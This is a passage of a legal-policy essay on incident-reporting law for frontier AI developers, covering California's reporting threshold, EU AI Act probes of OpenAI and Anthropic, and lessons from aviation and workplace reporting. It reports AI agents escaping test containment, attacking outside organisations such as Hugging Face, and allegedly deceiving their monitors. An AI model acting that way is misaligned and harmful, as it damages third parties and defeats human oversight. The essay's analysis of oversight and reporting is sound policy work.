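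The fourth kind does not require harm. It covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Act makes an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". That exception seems narrower than KQED's reading, under which the Act excludes the sort of evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and nobody has suggested that it was trying to make the agents deceive their monitors. If the agents did deceive their monitors, the state could arguably have demanded a report.

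Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors. The allegation is about OpenAI's models in general, but it is somewhat at odds with the state's position that the attack was not reportable. OpenAI's lawyers may well ask why one part of the state government calls these events a danger to the public when another did not think they required a report.

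The threshold determines only whether a developer must report an incident. An attack that falls below it can still result from carelessness. But the high threshold deprives a regulator of evidence. When an event meets the threshold, the developer must give the state a dated account within about two weeks, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. For the Hugging Face attack, the state depended on the victim detecting it and on what OpenAI chose to publish.

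Nobody has a reliable count of these incidents. By late July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a failure to contain a model, according to KQED. Their competitors may have better safeguards, or they may have had failures they didn't disclose. A court that treated silence as evidence of safety would penalise the two companies that disclosed.

OpenAI did notify the EU of the same attack under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

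### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission first used its new powers under the AI Act in August 2026, when it asked leading developers for information about security, safety and copyright. It later sent requests about the summer's incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, had found the documents both companies volunteered to be insufficient. Among other things, it wanted to know whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

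*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg story that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not accused either company of a breach.

The first dispute would probably be about whether the Act applies. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider puts it on the market or into service. Lawyers who spoke to the press in October argued that the Act therefore doesn't cover either incident, because both happened during tests. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission would probably answer that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

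Article 55 gives the Commission some support because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would add very little if the exclusion covered everything a company does before a launch. The best way to reconcile the two provisions may be to read the duty as starting once a company has a powerful model on the market, and as covering what the company then does with that model and closely related ones. On that reading, the duty would more easily cover OpenAI's use of GPT-5.6 Sol than its use of the unreleased model, provided that Sol was already on the European market when the test began.

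The Article also includes the phrase "at Union level", which may be why the Commission asked whether the attacks had affected any organisations based in the EU. Hugging Face is an American company with an office in Paris. An intrusion that affected no European data would be weak grounds for an EU fine.

Even if the exclusion protects the tests, the Commission could still use them as evidence. Suppose OpenAI told the AI Office that it could detect any dangerous behaviour by a model it sells. Its failure to notice 700 agents attacking another company would cast doubt on that assurance, whether or not the attack was itself a breach.

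### Will companies stop reporting?

A developer that reports a near miss tells the regulator when it happened and what caused it, which may help the regulator build a case against the developer. If reports regularly lead to prosecution, engineers may start labeling near misses "anomalies" and stop reporting them. Other developers with the same weakness would then lose the chance to fix it.

Aviation law limits how authorities and claimants can use safety reports. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting programme for pilots and mechanics, and claimants can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, although they can use the investigators' factual findings. In Europe, a 2014 regulation requires pilots, engineers and others to report listed safety events within 72 hours, even when nobody is hurt. In return, authorities generally can't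 bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only from the report. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

Workplace law gives companies much less protection. British employers must report certain "dangerous occurrences", such as a crane collapse or a pipeline leak, even if nobody is injured. Failing to report is an offence, and HSE can also prosecute over the event itself. Exolum was convicted even though it had reported its leak, but the Court of Appeal counted the report in its favour when it cut the fine. Under American workplace rules, recording or reporting an injury does not mean that the employer was at fault or broke a rule.

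The workplace approach is probably better for frontier developers, and the aviation approach for their employees. A pilot who admits a mistake may be risking a career, and often nobody else knows the mistake happened. A large developer has lawyers, profits from the activity and has logs of what its agents did. An AI law could require a short factual report of every escape that reaches an outside computer, without treating the report as an admission of fault, and leave the logs open to investigators. Prompt reporting would reduce any penalty.

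For incident reporting to work, the penalty for hiding an incident would have to be worse than the consequences of reporting it. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000 over its reporting. Comparing the report with video of the incident was enough, so the authorities did not have to prove that the car was unsafe.

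A reporting duty can't reveal incidents that the developer hasn't detected, however severe the penalty for concealment. By its own account, OpenAI didn't know about the July attack until Hugging Face told it, so it could not have reported the attack on the day it began. Undetected incidents also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose one developer has 100 escapes in a year and detects 90, while its competitor has 300 and detects 30. If both honestly report every escape they detect, the competitor appears three times as safe. A law that relied on these figures would reward the company that watched its agents less closely, so it would also have to require monitoring and let outsiders test whether the monitoring works.
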